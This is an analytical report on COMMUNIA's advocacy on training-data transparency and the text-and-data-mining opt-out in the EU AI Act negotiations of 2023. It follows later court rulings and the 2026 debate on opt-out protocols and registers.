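# COMMUNIA's position on training-data transparency and copyright in the EU AI Act negotiations of 2023

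## The EU opt-out rule and COMMUNIA's position before the negotiations

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. On copyright, the EU institutions negotiating it in 2023 had to decide what developers of AI models should disclose about their training material, and how the Act should connect to an existing rule that lets copyright holders keep their works out of automated analysis. COMMUNIA, a European association that campaigns for the public domain and for users' rights in copyright, wanted developers to remain free to train on most of what is openly available online, and it wanted them to tell the public what they had used.

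Training an AI model raises copyright questions because it involves copying. The developer of a language model or an image generator collects very large numbers of texts or pictures, many of them from the web, and uses them to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. EU law gives the exclusive right to copy a work to its rightholder, meaning the author, publisher, producer or other person who holds copyright or a related right in it. EU law has no equivalent of American fair use, a flexible defence that courts apply case by case, so a developer without a licence must fit its copying into one of a fixed list of exceptions.

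COMMUNIA grew out of a network that the European Commission funded from 2007 to 2011. Its members include Creative Commons, which publishes licences that many authors use to share their work freely. Its standing demands include requiring authors to register a work to get full copyright protection and giving creators a right to know their audience. It tied its view of AI training to both demands in COMMUNIA's *Policy paper #15 on using copyrighted works for teaching the machine*, issued in the association's name with no individual author. The paper concerns only EU law, and in the post announcing it, COMMUNIA's *Using Copyrighted Works for Teaching the Machine* (2023), the association left open what it or any single member might think about other jurisdictions.

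### Who may mine what

In 2019, the EU adopted Directive 2019/790 on Copyright in the Digital Single Market (the CDSM Directive), which introduced copyright exceptions for text and data mining (TDM). Under the Directive, TDM means using automated techniques to analyse digital text and data and so generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations.

Article 3 allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to copy works in order to mine them for scientific research, and rightholders cannot opt out. Article 4 allows everyone else, including commercial developers, to mine works for any purpose unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use. For example, if a photographer posts pictures on an open website with a machine-readable notice reserving text and data mining, a university group may still copy them for its research, but a company needs a licence.

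A real case can involve both articles. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, a legal blog post from spring 2023, discusses the image generator Stable Diffusion. The company behind it apparently paid LAION, a German non-profit, to produce a training dataset. Because Article 3's conditions are so strict, the post concludes that at least part of the mining more likely fell under Article 4, where opt-outs count.

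Both articles also require lawful access to the work, which COMMUNIA reads as including whatever is freely available online. However, *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU Court of Justice, wrote in November 2026 that developers may not use obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites or circumvent technical protection. Suno, an American company with a popular music generator, ripped songs from YouTube and circumvented the platform's "rolling cipher", a technical protection that hides the address of its audio files. The Munich Regional Court I (2026) set out these facts in a judgment of 31 July 2026, in a suit by GEMA, the German collecting society for music. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court held Suno had no lawful access to the songs.

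Rightholders can opt out content on the open web by machine-readable means, such as a file's metadata or a site's terms and conditions. But they also need a way to learn whether a work was in the training material, and Wolters Kluwer attributes the opt-out's weakness to this dependence on public datasets. Artists could opt out of an upcoming version of Stable Diffusion through a website, HaveIBeenTrained, and by late April 2023 the company that runs it counted more than a billion artworks removed. If a developer keeps its dataset secret, artists can still opt out, but they cannot search the dataset to find out whether the developer complied.

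The same lack of information hampers people who go to court. Like Company, which runs several web portals in Hungary, sued Google there, alleging among other things that Google had trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on the portals' articles. The Budapest court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the law allows such training without permission. In *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court to reject the training questions as hypothetical, because there was no evidence that Google had used the articles for training and because the special right of press publishers, on which Like Company relied, covers only online uses, which do not include training. Cornelißen writes that, on how rightholders can check that developers respect their opt-outs, Szpunar pointed to the summary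 of training data that the AI Act now requires. That requirement was still a draft clause in spring 2023.

### Policy Paper #15

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release. The European Parliament voted on its negotiating text on 14 June 2023. The three institutions then met in closed negotiations (trilogues) and reached a political deal in December 2023. The Parliament brought copyright into the Act late in the process, and a leaked draft of its text from spring 2023 contained a duty to publish a summary of copyrighted training data. COMMUNIA published its paper on 26 April 2023, seven weeks before the Parliament's vote.

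COMMUNIA accepted that creators had reason to fear for their livelihoods and that a few technology companies might end up with too much of the resources, but it held that copyright "is not designed to address all of" these concerns. It addressed only the copying involved in training and set aside questions about output, such as whether a generated picture can infringe someone's rights.

COMMUNIA first classified that copying as TDM. Machine learning relies heavily on correlations between features of the training data, and the Directive's definition of TDM includes correlations. COMMUNIA also noted that the Parliament's summary of the Directive gave the development of artificial intelligence as a reason for Article 4, and that the Commission had recently confirmed COMMUNIA's reading in answer to a parliamentary question. If this reading is right, the EU needed neither a new copyright exception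 for AI nor a new prohibition.

COMMUNIA next argued for an opt-out rule over an opt-in rule. Libraries digitising their collections had already found it hard to clear rights with thousands of owners, many of whom had never managed their rights or had stopped long ago. Training on the open internet involves far more owners. Under an opt-in rule, COMMUNIA said, developers could not use works whose owners don't manage their rights, because nobody would give permission. An opt-out rule would keep those works available and let rightholders who do care withdraw theirs, either to keep them out of training or to negotiate a licence, alone or collectively.

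This is a strong objection to a pure opt-in rule. Old forum posts are often in copyright, and no developer could trace the authors of millions of them. The argument also fits COMMUNIA's earlier support for registration, since both opt-out and registration require authors who want full control to act. But it does not show that silence means consent, because a crawler cannot distinguish an illustrator who has never heard of machine-readable reservations from one who has no objection.

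Commentators also disagreed about whom the opt-out would help. Paul Keller, long active in COMMUNIA, expected it to strengthen rightholders' bargaining position and lead to paid licences. Katharine Trendacosta and Cory Doctorow expected large companies to use their bargaining power to make artists sign away their "training rights" for little money, leaving those companies in control. Wolters Kluwer reports both views without endorsing either. The outcome depends largely on who holds the right once the contracts are signed, a question COMMUNIA did not address when it wrote of "creators and rightholders" together. Other scholars had made the opposite complaint, that the TDM exceptions were too narrow for AI development.

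COMMUNIA concluded from these two steps, in Recommendation 1, that the EU must maintain Articles 3 and 4 and preserve the opt-out for commercial uses. It also wanted the Commission to take an active part in defining technical standards for reservations, so that both sides would know what counted as a reservation.

Recommendation 2 called for a "robust general transparency requirement", under which providers of generative models would "publicly disclose the use of all materials used as training data", not only copyrighted works. COMMUNIA wanted creators to be able to know "which of their works have been used for training and how", so that they could decide whether to opt out. It also wanted compliance with EU copyright law to be verifiable "by anyone", especially rightholders. Apart from copyright, it argued that the public has its own interest in trustworthy AI.

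COMMUNIA qualified its recommendation by saying that disclosure should be "reasonable and proportionate" and impose no undue burden, which makes it hard to know how much developers would have to disclose. A description by broad category would be easy to write but would not tell an illustrator whether her drawings were in the dataset. A list of every web address copied might tell her. Nobody can compile a full list of only the copyrighted materials, as Wolters Kluwer explains, because the threshold for protection is low, authors need not register their works, ownership differs from country to country, and the records are poor. A duty to disclose all materials would spare developers from working out which are copyrighted and who owns them. They would still have a large volume of material to document, and COMMUNIA did not specify what level of detail it would accept as proportionate.

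### The two premises in court

It is still disputed whether training generative AI counts as TDM. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of scholars, accepted that the exception can cover some training operations, but not every stage from assembling a dataset to generating an image for a user. The Munich Regional Court I drew a similar distinction on 11 November 2025, when it ruled for GEMA in a suit against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025), the court applied the exception to the copying that creates a training dataset, but not to the training of the model itself. De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, a law firm's commentary, reads the ruling more narrowly, so that training stays within the exception as long as the model does not memorise protected works. Advocate General Szpunar's view is much closer to COMMUNIA's.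 In the Like Company case, he advised that the TDM exception permits training on protected works as a rule. He addressed the point only for completeness, and the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. The opinion is the most authoritative support so far for treating generative training as TDM, but it does not bind the Court, which has yet to give judgment.

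COMMUNIA's other premise, that copies of works are "in no way stored as part of the model weights", now looks weaker. Wolters Kluwer's *Memorisation in generative models and EU copyright law* finds a similar unspoken assumption in the Directive. In the OpenAI case, the Munich court found that the models contained the lyrics. The law firm CMS reports that the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics were stored only as probability values spread across many parameters, because the model could reproduce them recognisably. The court also held that the TDM exception did not apply, since a memorised text serves no further mining, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. The same court later forbade Suno to store six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", as model parameters in Germany. GEMA's side had obtained its evidence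 by entering each song's lyrics, title and style, using 176 identical prompts for one song and four for another. In Getty's suit against Stability AI, a British court had taken the opposite view of whether a model contains copies, as The Freelance notes, and Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the OpenAI ruling stretches the meaning of "reproduction". The Munich judgments may be overturned. The OpenAI case is pending on appeal, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, and RAUE (2026), GEMA's own lawyers, described the Suno judgment as not yet final. But even if the judgments are reversed on the law, some models can reproduce some of the works they trained on, so "in no way" was too strong. Equally, reproducing six songs from a dataset of millions of recordings is not evidence that a model stores everything. If the Munich reasoning survives, Article 4 could still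 cover the copying of most works for training, but a developer would need a licence for any work that the model memorised, whether or not its owner had opted out.

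## The Parliament's June 2023 amendment and COMMUNIA's objections

The European Parliament's amendment on training data dealt with disclosure. It left copyright law unchanged and did not try to settle whether AI training counts as text and data mining.

The Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an official summary. The vote covered the whole package of several hundred amendments, so it does not measure support for the copyright clause alone. The trilogues opened at nine that evening. *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act*, a Creative Commons post from the same day, calls this rare and attributes it to the political need for a deal before the 2024 European elections.

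### What the amendment required

The copyright clause was Article 28b(4)(c), in the text that the European Parliament (2024) later published in the EU's Official Journal. Article 28b set out duties for providers of foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks and which the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. Point (c) required certain providers to write and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data.

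The clause applied to providers of foundation models used in systems specifically intended to generate content such as text, images, audio or video. It also applied to companies that specialised a foundation model into such a system, for instance by adapting an open language model to write advertisements. A newspaper that only used a chatbot had no duty under it. Article 28b made no exception for free and open-source models, so a volunteer group putting an image generator on the market would have had to provide the same summary as OpenAI. The duty applied "without prejudice to" copyright legislation, so a developer could not make unlawful copying lawful by reporting it.

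The Parliament asked for a "sufficiently detailed" summary of how developers use copyrighted training data. It did not ask for a list of the copyrighted works, though people often describe the amendment that way. A developer could arguably write the summary without naming a single work. For example, it might report that it had trained on some hundreds of millions of captioned photographs from the open web, most of them probably in copyright, to teach the model to match pictures to words. It is unclear whether that would have been detailed enough.

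The spring draft required only "a summary" of the protected training data. Wolters Kluwer's blog had called even that "impossible to comply with", because nobody can reliably separate protected material from the rest. It suggested that legislators instead consider access to datasets, cooperation with rightholders and perhaps standard opt-outs. The Parliament's June amendment asked for a more detailed summary but still limited it to protected data, so the problem of identifying that data remained.

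### COMMUNIA's response

COMMUNIA responded in a post written shortly after the trilogues opened. It called the amendment "an encouraging sign and a step in the right direction", since a public summary might let rightholders check whether their opt-outs had worked, but it also raised three objections.

COMMUNIA objected first to the restriction to copyrighted data. It argued that developers should not have to know which of their materials are copyrighted, and that a special rule for those materials adds legal complexity for no good reason. EU copyright generally lasts for seventy years after the author's death, so if a crawler collected an engraving from the 1890s, the developer would need to find out who the engraver was and when he died before deciding whether the picture belonged in the summary. COMMUNIA instead proposed a duty to be transparent about all training data, as it had in its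 April policy paper. This is the best of the three objections, because the remedy is simple and takes nothing away from rightholders.

COMMUNIA also found "sufficiently detailed" too vague and asked what the provision would look like in practice. It returned to the point in November 2023, warning of legal uncertainty for everyone involved. The complaint is fair, although the "reasonable and proportionate" disclosure that COMMUNIA had asked for in April is no more precise. The Commission eventually filled in the detail with a template.

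COMMUNIA's last objection was that developers cannot report the author, the owner "or even the title" of the works they use, because for the vast majority of protected works this information "simply does not exist out there". It held rightholders responsible for releasing the information and attaching it to their works before developers could be expected to pass it on. This criticism doesn't quite apply to the amendment, since the Parliament had not asked for authors, owners or titles. It makes more sense as a warning about how negotiators might read "sufficiently detailed", as publishers were already asking for lists.

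COMMUNIA did not think any of this excused secrecy. It expected developers using publicly available datasets to comply simply by referring to them, even if the datasets had no detailed information on each work. A developer with a closed dataset could deposit it with a data trust, an independent custodian that would keep it accessible for checks on legal compliance. COMMUNIA thought the main problem was developers that disclosed nothing about their training data, and it named OpenAI. It argued that the law would have to force them to publish some documentation, and that they should "at least" be able to show they had not used works with an opt-out attached.

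It also suggested that the Commission bring developers, rightholders, civil society and academics together to work out the opt-out and the transparency rules without placing a disproportionate burden on developers.

### What a photographer would learn

Suppose a photographer sells her work through a stock-photo site that has reserved text and data mining rights in a machine-readable form. A developer's crawler copies one of her pictures from the site's public preview page. She wants to know whether the developer used the picture and, if so, whether it ignored the reservation.

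An itemised list by author and title would probably not help her, for the reason COMMUNIA gave: the preview file may have a number for a name, a short caption and no credit. But a crawler needs a picture's web address to fetch it, so a developer that keeps its crawling records can publish the addresses. She could then find her preview by searching for its address. If the entry had a date, she could compare it with the date of the site's reservation. She would still miss copies from sites she did not know about, such as a travel blog that had licensed and posted the picture.

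She would learn much less from the Parliament's summary. A detailed summary might name the stock-photo site, which would give her reason to be suspicious and perhaps to write to the developer. A vague one might mention only "images from the open web", which would add almost nothing to what she knew. She couldn't tell from either whether the ferry image was in the training data.

A list of dataset names could be nearly as useful as an itemised list if the datasets are public, but useless if they are private. LAION-5B, for example, is a public dataset of links to several billion images, with their captions. If a developer names it, a rightsholder can search it for her picture, though she can't be sure that the developer didn't filter the picture out before training. If the developer names only its own in-house collection, she can't check whether her picture is in it.

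In April COMMUNIA had said that creators should be able to know which of their works developers had used, and how. Its rejection of itemised lists is consistent with that position for public datasets, because creators can check the dataset itself, but fits poorly with it for closed ones. A data trust would meet the need if the photographer could ask the custodian about her ferry photograph. COMMUNIA did not specify who would have access "for purposes of assessing compliance with the law", and if only a regulator did, she would have to rely on the regulator to check.

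COMMUNIA's three objections also do not rule out every itemised list. A developer could list every web address it copied from without separating protected from unprotected material or naming authors and titles, and the list would not be vague. Rejecting such a list required other arguments, and COMMUNIA made two in November 2023. It cited the "unfathomable quantity" of data, and it argued that listing every entry would bring "no additional benefits" for checking whether a developer had respected opt-outs and had lawful access to its sources.

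LAION had already published billions of web addresses, which weakens the argument about quantity. Record-keeping might burden small developers, and COMMUNIA wanted rules that smaller players could follow, but any developer that runs a crawler can log what it fetches.

The claim about benefits is partly right. The name of a pirate site is enough to show whether a developer took material from it. And if a whole stock-photo site has reserved its rights, the photographer needs to know only that the developer copied pictures from it after the reservation. But rightholders can also put a reservation in the metadata of a single file, and then the name of the site doesn't show whether the developer copied her picture or only others it was free to copy. A developer may also have a policy of respecting opt-outs but use a crawler that fails to follow it, which an entry for her picture would reveal and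 a description of the policy would not.

By November, COMMUNIA said the purpose of transparency was to let creators check that developers had used lawful sources and respected opt-outs. This was narrower than its April promise. A photographer who had never opted out might still want to know that a developer had used her photograph, so that she could opt out before the next model, and COMMUNIA had given that reason for transparency in April.

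### Creators, publishers and the technology industry

Creative Commons, a COMMUNIA member, had taken much the same position on the day of the vote. It thought a summary could help rightholders who wanted to opt out, but that developers should not have to "literally list out every item". Naming a dataset such as LAION-5B or Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, would let rightholders find out whether developers had used their works, though only if they could search the dataset, as the photographer's case shows. Creative Commons also argued that open-source developers should not fall under the Act merely for putting a model in a public repository. In October, COMMUNIA's *Statement on Transparency in the AI Act* (2023), which several civil society organisations signed, again supported transparency beyond copyrighted data and opposed a duty to list every item.

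The Federation of European Publishers called the amendment a positive first step in *Book publishers welcome the adoption of the AI Act*, a press release from the day of the vote, but said that "a mere 'detailed summary'" would not allow rightholders to protect their rights. The federation's president, Ricardo Levi, demanded a detailed list of the books and articles that developers had trained on and where they had collected them. COMMUNIA's objection about missing information is much less convincing for books, because an e-book usually comes with its title and author, and a publisher has a catalogue to check against. The objection is sound for forum posts and uncredited photographs, which probably make up far more of the web than books do, but that is no reason to excuse developers from naming the books.

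On 26 September, thirteen organisations of writers, translators, journalists, musicians, actors and other creative workers welcomed the Parliament's proposal in the European Federation of Journalists' *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Draft AI Act* (2023). They asked the negotiators to extend it to the reproduction of any protected work and any personal data for training. The extension to personal data mattered to the voice actors among them, whose voices developers can imitate. Like COMMUNIA, they wanted a duty that went beyond copyrighted material. But they wanted it so that creators could give or withhold informed consent and be paid fairly, whereas COMMUNIA wanted to keep the opt-out.

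The same thirteen organisations went further on 23 November, in the European Writers' Council's *For an innovation and creator friendly AI Act* (2023). They called for "strong record-keeping" on the use of copyrighted content and wanted companies to prove that they had trained their AI lawfully. This was fairly close to COMMUNIA's position, which was that secretive developers should have to show that they had respected opt-outs. The organisations also asked the negotiators not to mention Article 4 of the CDSM Directive in the Act, because they considered the "legitimacy and effectiveness" of its opt-out unproven for this technology. COMMUNIA could not compromise on this, since its whole position rested on the view that the Article 4 exception covers AI training, and mentioning the opt-out in the Act would support that view.

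The technology industry wanted no copyright duties in the Act. Project DISCO's *Europe's AI Act Risks Being Derailed by Last-minute Copyright Debate*, an industry commentary, warned that new copyright requirements could prevent a deal before the end of 2023. The negotiators reached a deal in December that included copyright duties. Six associations, including BSA and CCIA, had made a fuller case on 27 November in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023). They pointed to the existing text and data mining exception and its opt-out. They considered more copyright rules out of place in a law mainly about health, safety and fundamental rights, and they complained that the negotiators were making such late additions without an impact assessment or stakeholder consultation.

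The procedural complaint has some merit, because the Parliament did raise copyright late. The appeal to the existing opt-out is weaker. COMMUNIA agreed with the industry that Article 4 was the right rule, and it wanted disclosure so that rightholders could enforce their opt-outs.

### The itemised list returns in 2026

The final AI Act kept the idea of a summary, but the demand for a list returned in a draft report on copyright and generative AI that the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee was preparing in January 2026. According to COMMUNIA (2026), the draft called for "an itemised list identifying each copyright-protected content used for training" and for detailed records of crawling. It covered both training and inference, when a system already in use fetches material from the web to answer a question. COMMUNIA said it supported transparency standards that complement the opt-out but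 considered these changes unimplementable. It also objected to the draft's reference to an "absolute right of creators", which it called a distorted view of exclusive rights.

The committee adopted its proposals two days later by 17 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Protect copyrighted work used by generative AI, say Legal Affairs MEPs*. The full Parliament followed with a resolution on 10 March 2026. In its press release on the resolution, *Protecting copyrighted work and the EU's creative sector*, Parliament demands that both providers and deployers supply an itemised list of all copyrighted works used in training, along with detailed crawling records. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system. A bank that licenses a chatbot, for example, is a deployer but does not have a list of the works used to train it.

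COMMUNIA has the better argument about the itemised list. The Parliament had returned to the restriction that COMMUNIA criticised in 2023 and combined it with far more detail, so a developer would have to decide, item by item, which of billions of files copyright protects. That objection does not apply to the crawling records, which a developer can keep without deciding anything about copyright. The photographer would need those records to find her ferry.

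The committee's draft also contained a presumption of use, under which a developer would have to prove that it had not trained on a work. By late January the drafters had made the presumption rebuttable, and COMMUNIA called this "a more reasonable demand". The presumption would help a rightholder in the position of Like Company, which lacked evidence that Google had trained on its articles. It resembles what COMMUNIA asked of OpenAI in 2023, when it wanted secretive developers to show that they had not used opted-out works.

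Another proposal in the resolution could reduce the need for lists. The Parliament asked the Commission to assess tools that would let rightholders exclude works from training using a few standard machine-readable formats, and it proposed the EU Intellectual Property Office as the trusted intermediary to manage and list the exclusions, according to the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. Rightholders would first have to register their works, supplying the information that COMMUNIA had found missing in 2023, and developers could then check their data against the register. The resolution does not bind the Commission, which replied in July 2026, and the current duty is still to publish a summary.

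## The Spanish presidency's text and the link to the opt-out

The Parliament's amendment would have given rightholders some information about what developers had used, but it did nothing to make developers respect an opt-out. Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, added a link to the opt-out in a compromise text it circulated that autumn.

Paul Keller, of the think tank Open Future, quoted the presidency's text in *Generative AI and copyright* on the Kluwer Copyright Blog. Before offering a generative model in the EU, a provider would have had to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train the model" and information on its "internal policy for managing copyright-related aspects". It would also have had to demonstrate that it had taken "adequate measures" to train the model in compliance with EU copyright law, particularly Article 4(3) of the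 CDSM Directive, which contains the opt-out.

The first duty reworked the Parliament's clause. It covered all training content, which met COMMUNIA's first objection to the Parliament's wording.

The second duty was new. The Parliament had mentioned copyright legislation only to say that its clause did not affect it. A developer could have ignored every opt-out and still complied with that clause by publishing an honest summary, and a rightholder who objected would have had to sue for infringement and prove the copying. The presidency text required developers to show that they had a way of respecting opt-outs. A developer that couldn't would breach the AI Act whether or not anyone sued. Keller expected this to put rightholders in a much stronger position to refuse training or charge for it.

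It also put into the Act the mention of Article 4 that COMMUNIA welcomed and the writers' and performers' organisations opposed.

### The joint statement of October 2023

On 23 October, the day before the negotiators were due to meet, Creative Commons published a statement that it had written with COMMUNIA. COMMUNIA presented it as a joint statement with Creative Commons and Wikimedia Europe. The introduction to Creative Commons' version, *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023), mentions "additional organizations" without naming them, so others may also have signed.

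The statement has four parts. In the first, on general transparency, the signatories supported more openness about all training data, arguing that it builds trust between creators and users. They wrote that copyright "is not the only prism" through which to see the Act's reporting duties. In the second, they asked the negotiators to keep the text and data mining exceptions, which they said "offer legal certainty and strike the right balance".

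In their third point, the signatories asked for lighter duties for small companies, non-commercial developers and models built with free and open-source software. They reasonably feared that burdensome requirements would leave AI development to a few rich companies, but a developer's size is a poor guide to how much it copies. LAION, for example, is small, but its dataset is enormous. A photographer has as much reason to want information from such a developer as from Google. The signatories did not explain which parts of the duty small developers should be spared.

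The fourth point dealt with the presidency text directly. The signatories welcomed the disclosure of copyright policies but still found the scope of the summary unclear. They wanted the negotiators to clarify the scope and an independent body, such as the planned AI Office, to work out the procedure.

### COMMUNIA's counter-proposal

Two weeks later, on 7 November, COMMUNIA went further and proposed replacing the "sufficiently detailed summary" altogether. It wanted the duty to focus on how developers had complied with copyright law while scraping and training, "instead of focussing on the content of training data sets". A developer of a generative system would have to publish a detailed explanation of its compliance policy, and that explanation would have to include two lists:

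- the websites and other sources from which it had copied training data
- the machine-readable opt-out protocols it had obeyed while gathering the data

COMMUNIA left the level of detail to the new AI body that the Act would create, which the Council wanted to call a Board and the Parliament an Office. The body would also describe best practice for developers, and COMMUNIA insisted that it be independent and accountable. Leaving the detail to this body would let the rules change as crawling changed, without a new law each time, but it also postponed the argument about how long the list of websites should be.

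The list of protocols is the best idea in the proposal. Suppose an illustrator has written a reservation into the metadata of her image files. If a developer reports that it obeys only robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should leave alone on a website, she learns that her reservation had no effect on that developer and that she needs to change her site's robots.txt. From a list of works, she would learn only that the developer had copied her drawings. COMMUNIA thought that creators would gain certainty from knowing which opt-out methods developers respected.

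"Certainty" is too strong, though, because neither list would show which of her drawings the crawler took or whether it obeyed her reservation.

The proposal also fits poorly with the first point of the October statement, where COMMUNIA had argued that transparency matters for reasons other than copyright. Someone who wants to know how much of a model's training text is in Polish, or whether it contains medical forums, needs a description of the content. Apart from the list of websites, which would help a little, an account of copyright compliance would tell them almost nothing. COMMUNIA could have called for both kinds of information, as the presidency text did.

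### No agreed way to opt out

A duty to respect opt-outs works only if developers can recognise them. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog, there was no generally recognised standard for machine-readable opt-outs in autumn 2023. Publishers had developed protocols, artist-led start-ups ran their own services, and AI companies had published their own specifications. Rightholders could not tell which of these a given developer would support.

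Keller found some willingness among the companies to respect opt-outs. The US Copyright Office had asked for views on AI that August and received nearly 10,000 responses. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Stability AI and Hugging Face all argued that training was fair use but conceded that they should respect opt-outs, at least voluntarily. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pointed to extensions of robots.txt that they had designed for their own models. Google presented its version, Google-Extended, as compliant with the CDSM Directive.

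Keller disputed this. Article 4(3) lets a rightholder reserve text and data mining by anyone, whereas Google-Extended applies only to Google. A rightholder who relied on such tools would have to opt out separately for every company that trains models, and could not do so in time for companies whose crawlers she had not yet heard of. In a policy brief for Open Future that September, Keller and his colleague Zuzanna Warso had therefore proposed that the Commission publish a list of publicly documented protocols and standards that rightholders could use for free. COMMUNIA had made a similar request in April.

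The protocols differ mainly in where they put the reservation. CMS's *EUIPO unpacks copyright risks in the age of GenAI*, which summarises a study by the EU Intellectual Property Office, distinguishes signals tied to a web address from signals tied to the work itself.

A robots.txt file applies to a web address. This suits a newspaper that runs its own website, because the newspaper can edit the file and a crawler can read it before copying anything. It works much less well for a photographer who licenses a picture to a travel magazine, because the magazine controls the file on its site and may allow crawlers that she wants to keep out.

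A signal tied to the work, such as a line in an image's metadata, can travel with the picture to the magazine's site, but it is easy to lose. De Champris (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, a commentary for Project DISCO, objects that people can alter metadata, that websites routinely strip it out and that it does not reliably show who owns the work. These are real weaknesses, though a photographer hasn't withdrawn her reservation just because a website deleted it. Most rightholders in the EU Intellectual Property Office's study combined several methods. CMS notes that, whichever method they choose, the signal only expresses the reservation, and the developer still has to configure its crawler to look for it.

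### The LAION appeal

A German case shows what can happen when a rightholder opts out in a form that machines cannot read. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION because it had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock-photo agency's website in 2021 while building its dataset. The agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated programs from collecting its content.

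The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim against LAION in 2024 under the research exception, but suggested in passing that a reservation in ordinary language might be enough. In December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal. It held that LAION could also rely on the general exception, because Kneschke had not shown that the technology of 2021 could read and act on such a reservation automatically.

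This supports COMMUNIA's view that the exceptions cover building training datasets, but it disadvantages photographers who had relied on an agency's terms. Its effect may weaken over time. If the test is what machines could read at the time of copying, a developer crawling the web in 2026 would struggle to argue that software cannot understand a sentence forbidding scraping. Rightholders would still have to guess what a court will later decide was readable, so a standard would serve them better.

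By then there were several candidates for an opt-out standard. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2* lists the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) and TDM·AI, both designed for Article 4(3), as well as C2PA and IPTC PLUS, broader systems for attaching information to media files that also allow opt-outs. They use different vocabularies, so a crawler that can read one may not be able to read another.

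### The Code of Practice and the Commission's list

The final AI Act kept the link to Article 4(3) but left the question of which opt-out signals to obey to the Code of Practice, which providers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply. While experts were drafting the Code, COMMUNIA and rightholders' organisations together opposed a commitment limited to robots.txt. They disagreed about whether training should need a licence, but both objected to an opt-out that only website owners could exercise.

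The final wording of July 2025 is broader. Signatories commit to following robots.txt. According to De Champris, they also commit to complying with protocols that standardisation organisations have adopted, and with other widely adopted, technically workable protocols "generally agreed" in EU-level discussions.

COMMUNIA and the rightholders got the principle they wanted, but "generally agreed" makes the last part of the commitment depend on the developers' consent. A developer that dislikes a protocol can oppose it and then cite the lack of general agreement. Until the parties agree, a photographer who uses metadata can count on much less from the Code than a newspaper that uses robots.txt. She may still argue that the Directive protects her reservation, since the Code does not change copyright law.

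The Commission sought that agreement through a consultation that closed on 23 January 2026, according to CMS's *AI Training vs Copyright* (2026). SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* reports that the Commission planned to hold workshops, publish a list of agreed protocols and review the list at least every two years. Keller and Warso had proposed something similar in 2023, but they wanted the Commission to identify the standards itself as a first step, without waiting for everyone to agree.

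The consultation covered seven protocols. The first workshop took place on 2 June, according to a notice from CEPIC, an association of picture agencies that took part (*European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop*, 2026). De Champris writes that the Commission delayed the second workshop because the participants disagreed.

De Champris considers none of the seven protocols fit for purpose and complains that the Commission gave particular attention to TDMRep and to a metadata protocol from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). French publishers developed TDMRep in a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), so it is not an official W3C standard. He would leave the matter to formal organisations such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which is working on a way to express preferences about AI use. He also objects that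 the Commission excluded the technology industry's trade associations from the workshops. That objection has some merit, but SCL notes that the Commission would invite the Code's signatories by default, so AI developers could speak for themselves.

The disagreement runs through a wider consultation on copyright reform that closed in June with 432 responses. In Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026), Keller used a language model to classify them, so his figures are approximate. He counted 151 responses from all sides that considered the current system of opt-out signals broken. But no replacement had much support:

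| Protocol | Responses endorsing it | Who supported or opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt | 34 | The most endorsements, but also the fiercest attacks from rightholders |
| TDMRep | 14 | A mix of publishers and technology firms |
| IETF's work on AI preferences | 13 | Almost entirely the technology industry |

CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, called robots.txt "an unacceptable format for opt-outs". It also rejected a central register, which it thought would add bureaucracy to a procedure that already worked badly. A register would let a photographer record her opt-out once, regardless of which website hosted the picture or whether its metadata survived. But somebody would have to match billions of files to the entries, and authors who had never heard of the register would not benefit.

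The question was still unsettled in the autumn. On 1 October, Keller and Posth's *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem* (2026) said that creators had no reliable way to communicate an opt-out to AI companies, which in turn had no reliable way to find the opt-outs they must obey. It proposed a system of certified registers. On 19 October, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) listed the same problems for the Commission, citing the lack of an agreed standard and disregard for existing tools such as robots.txt. It asked for a standard and an EU register of opt-outs.

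### COMMUNIA's 2026 response

COMMUNIA also answered the Commission's consultation on copyright reform. Its *Submission to the Call for Evidence* (2026) deals mainly with researchers, libraries, museums and developers of public-interest AI, and makes no proposal about how rightholders should express an opt-out.

It asks the EU to state explicitly that training and developing AI systems counts as text and data mining under Articles 3 and 4. In October 2023 COMMUNIA said these exceptions offered legal certainty. By June 2026 it reported "significant legal uncertainty" about how they apply to AI, and it called Article 4 "considerably less certain" than Article 3 for the developers it was concerned with.

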